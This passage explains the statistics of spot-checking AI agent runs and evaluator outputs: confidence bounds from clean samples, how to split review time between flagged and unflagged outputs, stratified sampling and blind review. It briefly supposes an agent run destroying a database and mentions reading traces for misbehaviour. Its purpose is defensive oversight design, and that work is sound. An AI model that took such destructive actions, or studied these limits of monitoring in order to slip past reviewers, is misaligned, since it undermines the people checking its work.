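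Physicists couldn't count lost Higgs bosons from random crossings alone. The collider makes roughly one of these particles a second in each of those detectors. If physicists kept 100 random crossings a second, they would record a Higgs boson about once every three or four days, among some 30 million other crossings. So they estimate these losses using simulations and the looser triggers.

### How many random checks are enough

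Suppose a fault occurs in a share p of all runs. The chance that n random runs contain no fault is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 300 clean checks, a reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the fault affects no more than about 1% of runs. For 1,600 clean documents, Grossman and Cormack give a slightly higher limit, 0.23% instead of 0.19%, because their method splits the 5% between the two ends of the interval.

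| Random checks | Highest fault rate compatible with finding none | Chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 1% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

Small samples can look more reassuring than they are. The 2026 paper on prostate scans found no cancer with a Gleason score of 7 or more among 42 patients with a PSA below 2. Even if those patients had been a random sample, the result would have been compatible with a rate of up to 7%, well above the 1% to 2% that Thompson's team found.

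Random sampling works much better for common losses than for rare disasters. At five minutes each, 30,000 checks would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A reader who overlooked 30% of faults would need about 43,000 checks for the same assurance. If the fault destroys a database, the reader might also see it only after the damage is done. For faults this rare, automatically monitoring every run and strictly limiting what a run can access work better than reading more samples.

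### Dividing time between flagged and unflagged outputs

Reading unflagged outputs leaves less time for flagged ones. Suppose the reviewer in the example has time for 630 readings per batch and gives 10% of them, or 63, to randomly chosen unflagged outputs. They will then leave about 14 sound flagged outputs unread, and will usually find no sound output among the 63.

Reviewers who read unflagged outputs learn about the evaluator, and they learn the most important part from the first few readings. If the evaluator had missed 1,400 sound outputs, reading 20 unflagged outputs at random would have a 96% chance of revealing at least one. Telling a good evaluator from a mediocre one takes much longer. Finding no sound outputs in a sample of 63 would show only that the evaluator's sensitivity was probably at least 24%. After ten batches of that size, the reviewer would have read 630 unflagged outputs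 and found about 4 sound ones. The estimated sensitivity would then be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 90%.

A team with a new evaluator should read a few dozen random unflagged outputs right away, then continue with a small share of each batch. Reading one in ten is a reasonable starting point for valuable work such as mathematics, but it would be hard to justify for tweaks to a hobby model. The team can reduce the share once its estimate of what the evaluator misses settles, and raise it again after a change to the evaluator or the agent, because older samples may no longer apply.

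The reviewer can also find more sound outputs by using the physicists' idea of sampling some groups more heavily. Suppose the reviewer can read 469 outputs and takes half from the 469 highest-scoring unflagged outputs and half from the other 8,901. They would find 11 or 12 sound outputs instead of 3. To estimate the total missed, they would count each sound output found in the high-scoring group as 2 and each one found in the other group as 38. The estimate would be only about 10% less precise than one from a simple random sample.

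Reviewers should see unflagged outputs mixed in with flagged ones and without labels, as in Grossman and Cormack's blind review, because a reviewer who knows that the evaluator rejected an output may dismiss it too quickly. If most flagged outputs are sound, mixing in unflagged ones also makes flaws more common in what reviewers read. This might keep them alert, as planted flaws do, although the experiments did not test it.

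To find side effects, reviewers should sample runs regardless of score and read their traces. Anthropic, for instance, used automated reviews of sampled traces to look for misbehaviour. To learn what an evaluator wrongly discards, reviewers would also have to judge the quality of the rejected work.
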